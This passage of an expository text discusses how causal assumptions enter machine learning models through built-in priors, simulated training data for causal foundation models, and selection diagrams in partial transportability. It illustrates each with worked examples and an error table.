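A prior requires an expert who understands the problem, and often specialised software that runs less efficiently than a standard transformer. Once built, it enforces its assumption without further data, even on inputs that nobody has observed. The main drawback is a loss of generality, as with the crystals. Priors also require knowledge that may not exist. Physicists know that energy doesn't depend on orientation, but nobody can say with the same confidence how to divide a street scene into causal modules.

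Extra training information requires less theory but more access to the world. Environment labels may already be in the records, though there may be too few environments to exclude every spurious feature. Explanations and paired observations take people's time. Interventions are the most informative, but Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, note that they can be expensive, impractical or unethical, for example when a doctor would have to give a patient a treatment that is probably harmful. Even disconnecting the instrument for some patients would leave their doctors without its reading.

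These trade-offs favour building in an assumption when it is exact, well established and useful for many tasks. When it is doubtful, the harm a wrong prior can do justifies collecting at least enough evidence to test it.

### Assumptions supplied as simulated data

Causal foundation models receive their assumptions about causes through their training data. Stith and colleagues describe them as networks that can estimate the effect of a treatment from a new dataset without further training. A common target is the average treatment effect,

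$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\,]$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome that a person would have with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both for the same person, so real datasets rarely contain the correct answer.

Causal foundation models are trained on simulated datasets, which can include the true causal effect. Developers choose a prior over causal models by writing a program that generates them at random. They simulate a dataset from each model, and the network learns to estimate the effect from the dataset. After training on many such models, the network takes a real dataset as context and returns an estimate in one step. In the traditional approach, an analyst proposes a mechanism, chooses a suitable estimator and tunes it, then starts again for the next problem. Stith and colleagues report that causal foundation models are much faster and more accurate than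 this approach.

The network approximates Bayesian inference, so its answer depends on the mix of models in the simulations. In the forward Gaussian model, setting $X$ to 3 gives $Y$ a mean of 3, while in the reverse model the mean is 0. If the simulations contained only these two models in equal numbers, the best estimate would be 1.5, which is wrong under either model. If 90 per cent of the simulations used the forward model, the estimate would be 2.7. More observations would not change either estimate.

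Stith and colleagues concentrate on settings where the data do determine the effect. The most important condition is ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. They acknowledge that nobody can test this in practice. In the earlier drug example, a causal foundation model that assumed ignorability and was given only doses and recoveries would probably return the misleading pooled slope of −0.8 instead of the true effect of 1. If the records also included severity, ignorability would hold and the model could find the true effect.

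Simulated priors are easier to revise than architectural ones, because developers can change the simulator and retrain the same network. Simulated priors can also represent uncertainty about the mechanism by including several kinds. But they still need a correct assumption, and a user who receives only the estimate may not notice which assumption produced it.

### A diagram of what may change

Partial transportability combines both sources more explicitly. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) ask how badly a given predictor could do in a new environment. Their method needs data from one or more training environments and a selection diagram, which is a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the new environment.

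The clinician example illustrates such a bound. In it, 70 per cent of exposed patients and 20 per cent of the others fell ill. A classifier that predicts illness only for exposed patients is therefore wrong about 30 per cent of the exposed and 20 per cent of the rest. If the diagram allows only the rate of exposure to change, the data and the diagram together guarantee that the classifier's error in any new hospital will be between 20 and 30 per cent, although they can't determine the exact figure.

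The calculation is harder when there are hidden causes. For variables with finitely many values, Jalaldoust and colleagues consider every set of causal models that reproduces the training data, obeys the diagram, and keeps each unmarked mechanism the same in the training and new environments. The bound is the highest error that any of these sets allows. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and make the unmarked ones share weights across environments. They then use a procedure called causal robust optimisation to search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

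One of their examples shows why the diagram is useful. A label $Y$ depends on ten observed causes $C$ and a hidden cause that reverses the label in 20 per cent of cases. $W$ is a noisy copy of the hidden cause. $Z$ is an effect of $Y$ that copies $Y$ 90 per cent of the time and otherwise copies $W$. Only the mechanisms of $C$ and $W$ differ between environments. The table shows the reported errors of three classifiers.

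| Inputs used | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| $C$ only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The equations themselves give slightly different figures, such as 2 per cent instead of 4 in the first row, but the comparison is the same. The classifier with the lowest training error in both environments fails in the new one. The classifier that uses only the observed causes is stable but makes many more errors than necessary. The best classifier in the new environment relies on an effect of the label, and the diagram's assumption that the mechanism of $Z$ will not change justifies this.

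The guarantee depends on that statement. Marking every variable would be safe but could make the bound too loose to be useful, while leaving out a necessary mark makes the bound false. In the virus example, a designer who marked only the exposure $X_1$ would conclude that the two-input predictor has an error of 0.8 in every new hospital, but the error would be 12.32 when the instrument broke.
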